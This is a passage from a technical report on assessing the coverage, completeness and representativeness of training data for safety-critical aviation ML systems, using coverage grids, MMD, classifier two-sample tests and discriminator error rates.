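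This check needs labels, because the network must learn whether a tank is present, and a discriminator that works without labels could miss the link between that answer and the time of day. The check also works only if somebody has recorded the time of day. Cima and colleagues suggest also examining the trained model to see which parts of an image affect its output. In one of their examples, a detector misidentified a traffic cone as a helicopter, perhaps because its training images showed a type of helicopter with a cone-shaped mounting under the rotor.

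### Counting cells

To measure coverage across combinations of parameters, developers can divide each parameter into bins and treat each combination of bins as a cell. Coverage is then the number of cells that contain data divided by the number of possible cells, excluding combinations that cannot occur, such as a stationary aircraft at 15,000 feet. Developers should fix the bins before seeing the result, since wider bins will almost always raise the score.

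The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of parameters, since m parameters with b bins each give bᵐ cells. With five bins each, six parameters give 15,625 cells and twenty give about 95 trillion. Even with six parameters and equally likely cells, the developers would need about 160,000 independent images on average to fill every cell by chance. In practice, some combinations are much rarer than others, so the developers would need many more images or would have to collect the rare combinations deliberately.

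Some researchers measure coverage geometrically instead. One method draws the smallest convex shape around all the data and measures its volume, but the shape can include large regions with no data. Another puts a sphere around each data point and adds up the volumes. Overlapping spheres can push the total above 100%, and the result depends heavily on the radius. A third method makes a smoothed estimate of the data's density, which scales better and can show where data are sparse. Stefani and colleagues review all three and note that they measure how much of the space the data fill, not whether the proportions are right.

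### Covering pairs instead of every combination

Software testers have long faced the same explosion of combinations. Their usual answer is combinatorial, or t-way, coverage, which requires every combination of values for every group of t parameters, whatever the other parameters are doing. The number of combinations to cover is

C(m, t) · bᵗ

where C(m, t) is the number of ways to choose t parameters from m. For pairs of six parameters in five bins, this is 15 × 25 = 375. Twenty parameters need 4,750, which is still a manageable number.

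An image with six recorded parameters covers 15 pairs, and a suitable set of 25 images covers all 375. Those images occupy only 0.16% of the 15,625 cells. Full pairwise coverage is therefore a very weak claim about the domain as a whole, and developers who report a coverage percentage should say which kind of coverage they mean.

Projection coverage is a more flexible version of t-way coverage. The developers choose a group of parameters, ignore the rest, and count the occupied cells. They can examine some pairs and a few larger groups that experts consider dangerous, and they can require ten or a hundred examples in each cell instead of one. If they use every group of t parameters and require one example per cell, the result is t-way coverage.

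Both methods can miss an interaction if it involves more parameters than they check at once. For example, a dataset might have 400 runway images in four equal groups: clear, high sun, dry runway; clear, low sun, wet runway; fog, high sun, wet runway; and fog, low sun, dry runway. Every pair of conditions from two different parameters occurs in exactly 100 images, so pairwise coverage is complete and the chi-squared statistic for any two parameters is zero. But the dataset has no image of a wet runway in fog under a low sun. This is the tank problem with one more parameter, and only a check of all three together will find it.

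Choosing how many parameters to combine requires judgement about the system. Covering all pairs may be enough if each failure depends on only one or two conditions. There is little assurance of this for a neural network, since its output can depend on all its inputs at once. A reasonable compromise is to cover all pairs, then add larger combinations where the physics of the camera or the flight suggests that conditions interact.

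### A domain of 192,000 cells

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) takes the stricter approach of requiring an example in every relevant cell. It appeared in April, four months before the study of proportions, and uses simulations of the same vertical collision-avoidance system. The method is meant to make full coverage feasible by shrinking the domain first.

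The developers start by merging related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then look for dependencies between the remaining parameters and use these to rule out cells that are impossible or irrelevant. Next, they choose the bins, making them narrower where a small change matters more to safety. Finally, a script counts the occupied cells and lists the empty ones, so the developers can simulate the missing encounters and repeat the count.

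The vertical system has five inputs, which the study divides as follows:

| Input | Range | Bins | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own climb or descent rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's climb or descent rate | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | Nine values | 9 | 1 |

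The full grid has 55,296,000 cells. Reducing two of the five inputs to a single bin each leaves 192,000, a cut of 99.7%, so most of the reduction comes from not examining those two inputs. The intruder flew level in all the simulations, and Stefani and colleagues argue that the previous advice does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the network still receives that advice as an input, so its output could differ between two situations in the same cell.

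Two rules then remove cells that the study considers harmless. The first removes altitudes too far apart for the aircraft to meet in the time left. The largest relevant altitude difference, in feet, at τ seconds before the closest approach is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

where 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision and 53.3 feet per second is the fastest climb or descent. From about 26 seconds out, the full range of altitudes is relevant. This depends on the intruder flying level. If it could also climb or descend at full speed, the full range would become relevant at about 13 seconds, and the rule would remove fewer cells.

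The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This rule seems to discard some combinations relevant to safety, although Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards none. Suppose the aircraft is 50 feet below the intruder and descending at 100 feet per minute, ten seconds before their closest approach. When they are closest, it will be only 67 feet below, which is inside the near-collision threshold. The system ought to advise a faster descent, yet the rule removes the cell because the aircraft are diverging.

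The two rules cut the number of cells by a further 60%, from 192,000 to 76,416. The simulations occupied 6,455 of the 192,000 cells (3.36%), but only 2,001 of those that remained (2.62%). The rules therefore removed more than two-thirds of the occupied cells. The volume of data gave almost no indication of how much of the domain it covered, since the file's 1.97 million rows could average as many as 305 per occupied cell.

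Low coverage was expected because the original simulations had a different purpose. The useful result is the list of 74,415 empty cells. A pairwise criterion would have been much easier to meet, since the three remaining inputs have 11,120 pairs of values before the two rules are applied, and 6,000 well-chosen points could be enough to cover them. In the August study, Stefani and colleagues say that EASA anticipates pairwise coverage of the operating parameters in its guidance, so the April method goes well beyond that.

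A covered cell contains one example, but nobody has yet checked whether the network gave the right advice there. Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They also call the study a proof of concept. It did not need the merging step, and it treated every part of a parameter's range as equally important. The harder test will be applying the method to a domain with dozens of related parameters, where experts must decide which of the trillions of cells they can safely ignore.

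The two studies also use different domains for nominally the same system. The April domain covers altitude differences up to 1,500 feet and times up to 60 seconds, while the August limits are 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Both papers say the exact numbers are meant to demonstrate a process. In a real certification, changing the domain like this would alter the coverage figure even if the data stayed the same, so the developers would have to settle the domain first.

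### What the MLEAP project found

Before these studies, EASA had commissioned a two-year project to find out which existing tools could help. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis reviewed more than 80 references, chose the most promising methods, and tried many of them. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports that few of the methods were designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and that the literature on assessing either was modest.

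The closest match was a search for "maximal uncovered patterns", which are the broadest combinations of conditions with too few examples. Suppose the developers want at least 50 images of each combination. If they have 60 images in fog and 1,000 under a low sun, but only three with both, the search reports "fog and low sun". If they have only three images in fog altogether, it reports "fog" and leaves out the narrower combinations that include fog. Reporting only the broadest gaps would make a list of 74,415 empty cells much easier to read.

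The consortium had to write its own software for the search, and first tried it on the records of 891 *Titanic* passengers, sorted by sex, class and survival. The software found the known imbalances, such as the small number of men among the survivors. The choice of threshold strongly affected the results, and the method suits short lists of categories, not raw images. The consortium still considered the method one of the most exhaustive tools available.

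Other methods had misleading names. The "completeness ratio" often used for medical databases is the share of records with no missing values. By this measure, 21% of the *Titanic* records were complete. A collection of runway images with every field filled in would score 100%, even if none were taken in fog.

The consortium also used principal component analysis, which compresses many parameters into a few, to look for visible gaps in data from a collision-avoidance system for drones. The plot showed gaps, probably because most parameters took only 5 to 41 fixed values, which the team discovered by counting the distinct values of each parameter. The consortium called its results on these data inconclusive.

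The entropy comparison was more encouraging. Two teams had photographed crops and weeds with different kinds of camera, one of which produced false-colour images. The entropies of their images followed similar patterns, and the consortium suggested that one team's data could represent the other's. That suggestion deserves some caution, because entropy reduces a picture to a single number and ignores where the pixels are, so two very different collections can easily have similar entropies. A direct test would be to train a model on one team's images and measure its errors on the other's.

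Cleanlab, an open-source tool for finding faulty data, flagged 3,445 problems in 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Most were outliers, and others were near-duplicates or possible labelling errors. The results depended heavily on the model behind the analysis. When the consortium replaced the 97%-accurate model with a 75%-accurate one, Cleanlab flagged mostly clear, ordinary digits. The tool can help clean a dataset, but it examines only the images the dataset contains, so it can't reveal a condition that is missing altogether.

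A score for the similarity of two speech datasets failed an even simpler test, which compared two identical sets of three recordings. The score should have been 1, but three runs gave 0.85, 0.88 and 0.66. The consortium traced much of the problem to the learned embedding, which gave different numbers for the same recording each time. A better embedding raised the score to 0.96. But comparing two sets of three recordings took ten minutes, which rules the method out for datasets of a realistic size.

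The team had more success with measures of a trained model's internal activity, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that respond strongly to an input. On handwritten digits, the validation and test sets produced almost identical patterns. Misclassified inputs tended to activate more neurons than average at some thresholds, which might help identify unusual cases. But if a network was trained on data without fog, these measures won't necessarily show that fog is missing, so they can only supplement a comparison with the operational domain.

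*MLEAP*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that no single tool is enough and that all of them need expert analysis. The two DLR methods have since improved the situation a little by addressing completeness and representativeness directly, and the April one produces a list of gaps that developers can act on. But both methods have only been demonstrated on simulated collision avoidance with a handful of numerical inputs, and the DLR papers still describe the field as lacking a standard engineering process. Developers working with images must also find a way to test what their list of parameters leaves out.

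## Building a discriminator that works on raw inputs

A discriminator that works on raw images has to handle 786,432 numbers per image instead of a handful of parameters. Even if developers recorded only whether each number was high or low, their grid would have 2^786,432 cells, a number with more than 236,000 digits. Nobody can say exactly which part of this space real images fill. Cima and colleagues give the example of all the images a camera could capture over Switzerland within the concept of operations.

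Comparing images pixel by pixel doesn't help much in judging whether they show similar scenes. Two photographs of the same runway taken a moment apart can differ at most pixels because the aircraft has moved, while images of overcast approaches to two different airfields may have similar pixel values because both are mostly grey. Developers therefore usually compute an embedding of each image first and run the test on the embeddings.

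### Embeddings and the one-way rule

A test on embeddings can show that a dataset is wrong, but not that it is right. To see why, let P be the reference distribution over images and π the embedding. For any region B of the embedding space, the probability that an embedded image lands in B is

P(π(x) ∈ B) = P(x ∈ π⁻¹(B))

where π⁻¹(B) is the set of all images that π sends into B. A wrong probability for any B therefore counts against the dataset, but the test checks only those sets of images that π can tell apart.

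If π keeps only average brightness, for example, extra images taken under heavy cloud can hide a lack of low-sun images. Something similar happens with real collections. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network to identify which of three web collections an image came from. It was right 82.0% of the time with full images and 48.5% of the time when they replaced each image with its average colour. Guessing would score 33.3%. Most of the remaining success came from YFCC being darker than the other two collections, CC and DataComp. Those two have very similar average colours, so a test on average colour alone would detect little difference between them.

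Principal component analysis embeds the data by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used it to reduce the 3,072 numbers in each CIFAR-10 photograph to 32 components, which kept about 80% of the variance. However, a direction with large variance is not necessarily important. A distant runway covers few pixels and adds little to the variance, so the analysis may discard it and keep the colour of the sky.

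An autoencoder can learn a more flexible embedding. An encoder network compresses the image to a short code, and a decoder network tries to rebuild the image from it. Training adjusts both to reduce the difference between the image and its reconstruction. Cima and colleagues point out that developers can measure this difference on test images to estimate how much the code has lost. But a low average error has the same weakness as a high share of variance, since a decoder can omit the runway and still get most pixels right. It is also hard to work out which codes correspond to possible images, or how probable each should be. Developers therefore compare the dataset's codes with those of a reference sample rather than with a formula.

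Many recent studies use features, or embeddings, from a network already trained for another purpose, such as recognising objects. These features describe content better than pixels do, but *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that two-sample tests can give different results in different embeddings. Developers should choose the embedding before they see the result, for the same reason that they should fix their bins in advance.

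They should also fit the autoencoder on images that they will not use in the test. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so reusing those images in the test could make two samples from the same distribution look different. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting their embeddings on one set of images and comparing two others.

### A reconstruction model with a threshold

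The simplest construction uses the autoencoder's error as a measure of how unfamiliar an image is. To look for gaps in a dataset, developers can proceed as follows:

1. Train an autoencoder on part of the dataset.
2. Measure its error on the rest of the dataset, and set a threshold that only 1% of those images exceed.
3. Measure its error on the reference sample, and count the images above the threshold.
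4. Check whether the count is much higher than 1%, and look at the images concerned.

Suppose the dataset has no low-sun images, but 100 of the 1,000 images in the reference sample are low-sun. The threshold might flag 60 of those and nine of the other 900, for a total of 69. It would flag only about ten by chance, with a standard deviation of about three.

An autoencoder trained on the reference sample and applied to the dataset, rather than the other way round, would act like a runtime monitor. It could find a stray image in the dataset but could not show that the low-sun images are missing.

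This construction detects missing conditions better than underrepresented ones. If the dataset has 1,000 low-sun images out of 200,000, the autoencoder may learn to reconstruct such images well and flag none of those in the reference sample, even though they are 20 times too rare in the dataset. A density model, which estimates how probable each embedded image is, could in principle detect the shortage. Both kinds of model can make mistakes with simple images. Fog hides detail, so an autoencoder may reconstruct a foggy image well even if its training data contained no fog.

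Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system that uses an autoencoder to flag unfamiliar images in operation. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder enough to use it to enforce safety. It seems equally unwise to accept a dataset as complete based on an autoencoder alone, though the flagged images are an easy source of clues about what the data may be missing.

### A kernel two-sample test

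Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole collections instead of scoring images one at a time. It relies on a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embedded images are. A common choice is

κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ controls how quickly it falls, and Rabanser and colleagues set it to the median distance between points in the pooled data. For dataset images x and reference images y, the statistic is

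MMD² = mean κ(x, x′) + mean κ(y, y′) − 2 · mean κ(x, y)

where x and x′ are different images from the dataset, and y and y′ are different images from the reference sample. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero.

A permutation test shows how far from zero is too far:

1. Compute MMD² for the two sets.
2. Pool the images and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
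3. Compute MMD² again for these groups, and repeat the shuffle 999 times.
4. Count the shuffled values at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000.

If 12 shuffled values are at least as large, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013, and a test at the 5% level rejects the dataset.

Frames from one approach are not independent, so the developers should shuffle whole flights. *VANE* (2026), a study of robot control, similarly estimates the uncertainty of its MMD values from 500 resamples of complete episodes rather than individual frames.

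A simplified case shows what MMD responds to. Suppose the embedding sends every low-sun image to one point and every high-sun image to another, so far away that the kernel between them is zero. If the share of low-sun images is p in the reference and q in the dataset, the formula reduces to

MMD² = 2(p − q)²

If fog makes up 10% of the reference and 0.5% of the dataset, this value is 0.018. If fog makes up 0.1% of the reference and is missing from the dataset, the value is 0.000002, about 9,000 times smaller. Like Cramér's V, MMD is therefore unreliable for finding rare conditions.

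The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of images. A dataset of 200,000 images has about 20 billion pairs, so Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on no more than 1,000 target images. The reference sample is often much smaller than the dataset, but *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) advises against cutting the dataset to the same size. In a comparison of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images with 2,031 from a later collection, CIFAR-10.1, tests that used more of the larger set were better at detecting the difference.

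Developers who want to track MMD as they add data should keep σ fixed. *VANE* sets σ once from the reference data, so its MMD values for different test suites are comparable. *Domain Shift in Echocardiography* (2026), which compares collections of heart scans, sets σ separately for each pair of datasets, so part of a change in MMD may come from a change in σ.

Kernel tests also become less sensitive as the number of dimensions grows. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) reviews this problem and one response to it, training a neural network to supply the kernel. Developers train the network on part of the data to make the difference between the sets as clear as possible, then run the permutation test on the rest. This method is close to training a classifier.

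### A classifier that separates the dataset from the reference sample

If two sets of images come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than chance at telling which set a new image belongs to. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test with five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of images from the two sets, and label the dataset images 0 and the reference images 1.
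2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a held-out part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out part.
5. Compare this accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

With n held-out images, the accuracy of a guesser has a standard deviation of √(1/(4n)). Suppose the classifier gets 54% right on 1,000 images. The standard deviation is 1.58 percentage points, so

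z = (0.54 − 0.50) / 0.0158 ≈ 2.5

Random guessing would do this well only about 0.6% of the time, so the developers can reject the hypothesis that the two sets come from the same distribution. The 0.6% figure assumes that the held-out images are independent. If frames from one flight appear in both the training and held-out images, the classifier can recognise the flight, and its accuracy will be too high.

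An accuracy just above chance can be a sign of a twentyfold shortage. An accuracy of 54% means that the classifier has found a group of images that is 8 percentage points more common in one set than in the other. If images with low sun make up 10% of the reference and 0.5% of the dataset, and nothing else differs, a classifier that recognised low sun perfectly would be right on 10% of the reference images and 99.5% of the dataset images, giving an accuracy of 54.75%.

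The classifier's output contains more information than its accuracy. Let D(x) be the probability it gives that image x came from the reference sample, p(x) the density of images in the reference and q(x) their density in the dataset. With equal-sized sets, Bayes' theorem gives the ideal output as

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

Then 1 − D(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), and dividing one by the other gives

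D(x) / (1 − D(x)) = p(x) / q(x)

D/(1 − D) is the density ratio, which is how many times as probable the image is in the reference as in the dataset. For a low-sun image, D is 0.1/0.105, or about 0.95, and the ratio is 20. For a high-sun image, the ratio is about 0.9. If the two sets differ in size, the developers multiply D/(1 − D) by the number of dataset images used in training divided by the number of reference images used.

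Developers can rank the reference images by this ratio and look at the top hundred. If most show a low sun, the developers know which flights to make next, even if nobody had listed sun height as a parameter. A ratio close to zero means that images like that one are far more common in the dataset than they should be.

Rabanser and colleagues used this method to find a difference between the training and test images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the two sets were supposed to come from the same distribution. Many of the images their classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, while those in the test set were more open and centred. A separate test of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, though the difference did not appear to harm a digit classifier.

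High ratios are sensitive to small errors in the classifier's output. An output of 0.95 gives a ratio of 19 and one of 0.99 gives 99, so a slightly overconfident classifier can exaggerate a gap fivefold. As a check, the average ratio over held-out dataset images should be about 1. In the low-sun example it is 0.005 × 20 + 0.995 × 0.905, which is 1. If the dataset has no examples of a condition, the true ratio is infinite, and any number the classifier gives shows only that the condition is very under-sampled.

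Accuracy also doesn't reflect how confident the classifier is in each answer. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) instead builds its statistic from the classifier's probabilities, which approximates a test based on the density ratio. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) adds that classifier tests are poorly suited to small datasets, because images used to train the classifier can't also be used to measure its accuracy.

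### How the constructions compare

Rabanser and colleagues compared these methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered one set of images in various ways, such as adding noise, rotating the images or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the change. The table shows detection rates, averaged over all the changes, for different numbers of images from the altered set.

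| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests on a label classifier's outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Separate tests on each pixel value | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder's codes | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the sets | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method used a network trained to recognise the digits or objects. It applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each of the network's ten outputs and rejected if the smallest p-value was below 0.05 divided by ten, which keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% or less. Testing outputs separately could miss a fault like the one in the tank story, where only the combination was wrong, but it did at least as well here as testing them jointly. The MMD results also show that an embedding helps, even one from an autoencoder with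 random weights.

The results for removing a class are more informative about completeness than the average. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, which is similar to the low-sun example. Rabanser and colleagues removed 10%, 50% or all of the examples of one class. The best method detected this 7% of the time with 100 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. At the same sample sizes, it detected large rotations, shifts and zooms 70%, 97% and 100% of the time. A gap in the data seems much harder to detect than a change that affects every picture. The test was also fairly favourable, because the network had an output for the missing class, whereas a network that estimates a runway's position has no output for low sun.

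*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeats several of these experiments with newer tests. Changes an attacker would make to mislead a network were the hardest to detect when only a small fraction of the images had changed.

The trained classifier's poor result with 100 images is unsurprising, since it had only half the data to train a fairly large network. Simpler classifiers need less data. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used a network with 20 hidden neurons to separate positive from negative facial expressions, and it succeeded in 99.7% of trials with 201 held-out examples. For developers with a few hundred reference images, a small classifier on top of a good embedding is probably the best starting point. With thousands of images, a larger classifier becomes competitive, and it can rank the missing images.

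*Validating Machine Learning-based Highly Automated Driving Functions by Diversity* (De Candido, 2023) applied these tests to two public datasets of highway driving, highD and NGSIM. Classifiers identified which dataset a recording came from with more than 90% accuracy, but scored about 50% when both samples came from the same dataset. MMD led to the same conclusions. The difference between the datasets reduced the accuracy of lane-change prediction models by up to 70%.

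### Naming the dataset

The largest experiments of this kind come from research on bias in image collections. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images from each of YFCC, CC and DataComp to identify which collection an image came from. All three collections are large, varied and meant for general training. The network classified 84.7% of new images correctly. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

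Liu and He also ran a control that developers should copy. They drew three random samples from a single collection and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images in each sample, the network could memorise its training images and reach 100% accuracy on them, but its accuracy on new images stayed at about 33%, which is chance. High training accuracy is therefore not evidence of a mismatch. If a discriminator scores above chance on new images in this control, the test is flawed, for example because near-duplicate frames appear in both the training images and the new ones.

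A weak classifier can cause the opposite error by missing real differences between datasets. With the same 10,000 training images per collection, the network scored 43.2% after ordinary training, but 72.4% when Liu and He also cropped, distorted and mixed the images at random. A developer who wants the dataset to pass therefore has an incentive to train the discriminator badly, and an assessor should ask what differences the discriminator has been shown to detect.

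The size of the difference was surprising, but these results don't show that any of the collections is unfit for use, because none of them is a reference sample for the others. High accuracy shows that the collections differ, but finding out how they differ requires further analysis.

Zeng and colleagues tried to do this by removing different kinds of information and training a new classifier each time. The results below are for the same three collections.

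| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of object types | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

Developers can use the same method on a failed dataset. If a classifier can separate the sets from the outlines alone, the runways or their surroundings probably differ. If it needs colour to separate them, the difference may come from the weather or the camera.

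### Differences that do not matter to the task

The main objection to these tests is that a classifier will use any difference that helps it, including ones irrelevant to the task. If the dataset's images and the reference images went through different compression software, a classifier might separate them almost perfectly even if both sets showed the same runways in the same weather. This is worse than an ordinary false alarm because every reference image would then have a high density ratio, and the low-sun images would no longer stand out.

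Camera differences are hard to isolate. *Cross-Camera Cow Identification via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026) applied MMD to the raw pixels of images from several cameras and found a significant difference between every pair. The cameras were in different places, so the result does not show how much of the difference came from the equipment and how much from the scene.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, make this objection to the web-collection experiments. The collections contain images of different original sizes, and resizing an image to a standard size leaves faint traces. To test whether networks use these traces, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures. Networks trained on the real collections assigned 75% to 83% of the textures that started at 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp, where that size is common. They assigned about half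 of those that started at 640 by 640 to CC, where that size is common.

In another experiment, they shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224. This disrupted the traces, and accuracy fell from 84–87% to 68–72%. When they trained networks on only the detail lost in resizing, accuracy rose to about 89%. That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lost detail includes objects' sharp edges as well as traces of resizing.

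Liu and He had tried to rule out such explanations by blurring the images, adding noise and changing the colours. Accuracy stayed above 75% in each case. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these changes leave the resizing traces largely intact. They compare the problem to Whac-a-Mole, because a classifier that loses one irrelevant clue can switch to another.

Saleknia and Sabokrou instead grouped the images into three clusters without telling the algorithm which collection each image came from. They used features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images. The clusters matched the collections only 46.95% of the time. Larger versions of DINOv2 did no better, although they were much better at recovering the object classes in CIFAR-10. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the classifier results suggested.

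This seems to go too far. A one-sentence description contains no resizing traces, yet Zeng and colleagues' classifier identified the source from such descriptions 63.8% of the time. Clustering can also miss real differences because it looks for the largest groups in the data, which may be types of scene that all the collections share. Clustering runway images into two groups, for example, might separate grass surroundings from tarmac. Even if it separated low sun from high sun, the groups would match the two sets only 54.75% of the time in the earlier example. Clustering is therefore a poor test of completeness, though Saleknia and Sabokrou's experiments show that high classifier accuracy is not enough to establish a difference in content.

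A pretrained embedding doesn't remove the problem either. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) tested 47 pretrained networks and found that many of their features recorded how an image had been compressed, sharpened or resized. The effect was strongest in networks trained to match images with captions. With some of these, a simple classifier could identify which of six compression levels had been used more than 80% of the time. The effect was generally weakest in networks trained without labels or captions, perhaps because their training distorts images heavily. Saleknia and Sabokrou still found traces in DINOv2, which is also trained without labels or captions. They enlarged DataComp images with software that adds detail, and a simple classifier on DINOv2's features could tell the enlarged images from the originals 76.6% of the time.

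Preventing irrelevant differences is easier than removing them afterwards. Developers should use the same camera model, file format and processing software for both sets. They can then check for remaining traces with a control like one Ramos and colleagues built from 730 pairs of photographs, where each pair shows the same scene through two types of camera. If a discriminator can separate runway images paired in this way, it is responding to the equipment. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) describes a simpler control from earlier research, in which a classifier is trained on small, seemingly blank patches of background. If the classifier succeeds, it must be using something other than the object of interest. This control is less conclusive for runway images, because a patch of empty sky still contains information about the weather and the sun.

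### Testing on the features the task uses

The usual reply to the objection is to take the embedding from the model that will perform the task. If a runway network has learned to ignore compression, its features should barely change with it, and a test on those features should pass. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) takes this approach with satellite and aerial photographs. It trains a network to classify types of land, then uses the network's features to compare its own data with two other collections. The success of label-classifier outputs in Rabanser and colleagues' comparison also supports the idea.

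The drawback of task features is that the model learned them from the dataset under test, so they can hide the gaps that the test is meant to find. Suppose every training image shows a runway in clear weather. The model may learn to rely on the runway's two bright edges and discard most other information. Fog makes the edges faint, so a foggy approach might produce the same features as a clear one from further away. If the reference distribution includes distant approaches, the dataset could pass the test even though it contains no fog and the model's distance estimates in fog may be badly wrong.

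They also have practical drawbacks. The developers can't run the test until they have trained a model, when new flights are more expensive to arrange, and they must repeat it whenever they retrain. The evidence about the data also depends on the model, which weakens it as a separate part of the safety case.

Task features don't always filter out irrelevant traces either. Ramos and colleagues showed that compression and camera type can affect which images a network treats as similar, sometimes more than the content does. Compression then matters to the network, even though it has nothing to do with runways. Developers can test for this by recompressing some labelled images and measuring whether the model makes more errors. If it does, they should treat the compression mismatch as a real defect in the dataset.

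A sensible compromise is to run the test on two embeddings, one from the task model and one from a general network trained on other data. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) does something similar with medical images. It uses the task model's outputs for one test and MMD on a separate network's features for another. If only the task features differ, the general network has probably missed a detail the task model uses. If only the general features differ, the difference may be harmless, or the task model may have discarded the information that would reveal it.

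Labels can help to show whether a detected difference harms the task model. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the images that the classifier most confidently assigns to the reference, and measuring the task model's accuracy on them. They tried this on photographs of objects taken from different angles, with angles from one half of a full turn in one set and angles from the other half in the other. The tests detected a clear difference between the sets, but the model recognised the objects equally well in both. They estimate that this check requires labels for 0.1% to 1% of the images in the sample.

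For a runway system, the developers might label the 200 reference images with the highest density ratios and test the model on them. If the model fails on many of them, the gap matters. If it succeeds, that is evidence that this model can handle them, but the dataset still lacks those images, and a model retrained on the same data might do worse.

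## Error rates, sample size and testing the discriminator itself

Any discriminator will sometimes reject a good dataset and sometimes accept a bad one. Developers need to know how often it makes each mistake before they rely on a result. They also need to set acceptable error rates before they see the result, because a team that has spent months collecting images will find it easy to argue that a borderline score is good enough.

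### Setting the error rates in advance

Section 6.2.8 of the 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean sets requirements for a discriminator and ways to verify them. According to the follow-up report by Cima and colleagues, neither depends on the technique, so both apply equally to a chi-squared test and a neural network. The follow-up characterises a test by its false alarm rate and miss rate, but gives no target for either. It makes the required level of confidence depend on the safety argument for the whole system and on whether developers use the discriminator during development or in flight.

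False alarms and misses have different consequences in each use. A false alarm about a dataset might lead to a few extra flights, while a miss can affect every aircraft that carries the system. In flight, a false alarm can take guidance away from a pilot during an approach. A 90-second approach filmed at six frames a second has 540 frames, so a false alarm rate of 1% per frame means about five false alarms per approach.

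Cima and colleagues also want developers to quantify the residual probability that OOD data go undetected. For a single frame, this is the probability that the frame is OOD multiplied by the miss rate for OOD frames. If one frame in 1,000 is OOD and the monitor misses 2% of those, one frame in 50,000 is an undetected OOD input. Developers can measure the miss rate on test images, but they can learn how often OOD frames occur only from knowledge of the service conditions. The miss rate is an average over kinds of OOD input, so it can change when the mix of inputs changes.

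### Choosing a threshold

In the runway system that Balduzzi and colleagues studied, for example, one network finds the runway and crops the image around it, and an ensemble of four similar networks estimates the runway's geometry from the crop. A monitor computes a score from the uncertainty the four networks predict and the disagreement between them, and rejects the crop if the score is too high. Balduzzi and colleagues tested the monitor on valid crops and on crops from earlier flights in which the first network had mistaken something else for a runway. The table gives their results for three thresholds, each a multiple of the score that 99% of the training images stayed below.

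| Threshold | Valid crops rejected | Share of accepted crops with no runway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.66 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 1.06 | 0.9% | 12.4% |

They chose 0.66 because it maximised the product of the share of valid crops that were accepted and the share of accepted crops that were valid.

The last column depends on how many crops without runways were in the test, so it is not a miss rate. At the chosen threshold, the miss rate would be 1.4% if the test had equal numbers of valid crops and crops without runways, but nearly 14% if it had ten times as many valid crops. The table still shows that raising the threshold from 0.66 to 1.06 cuts false alarms by three quarters but multiplies misses by about ten.

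Maximising a product ignores the consequences of each error in service. It would be better to set a maximum miss rate for each kind of OOD input, find a threshold that meets it, and then check whether the false alarm rate is tolerable. If no threshold satisfies both limits, the developers need a better discriminator. They should also measure the final error rates on new inputs, since a threshold usually performs slightly better on the inputs used to choose it.

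### Testing on inputs from inside and outside the domain

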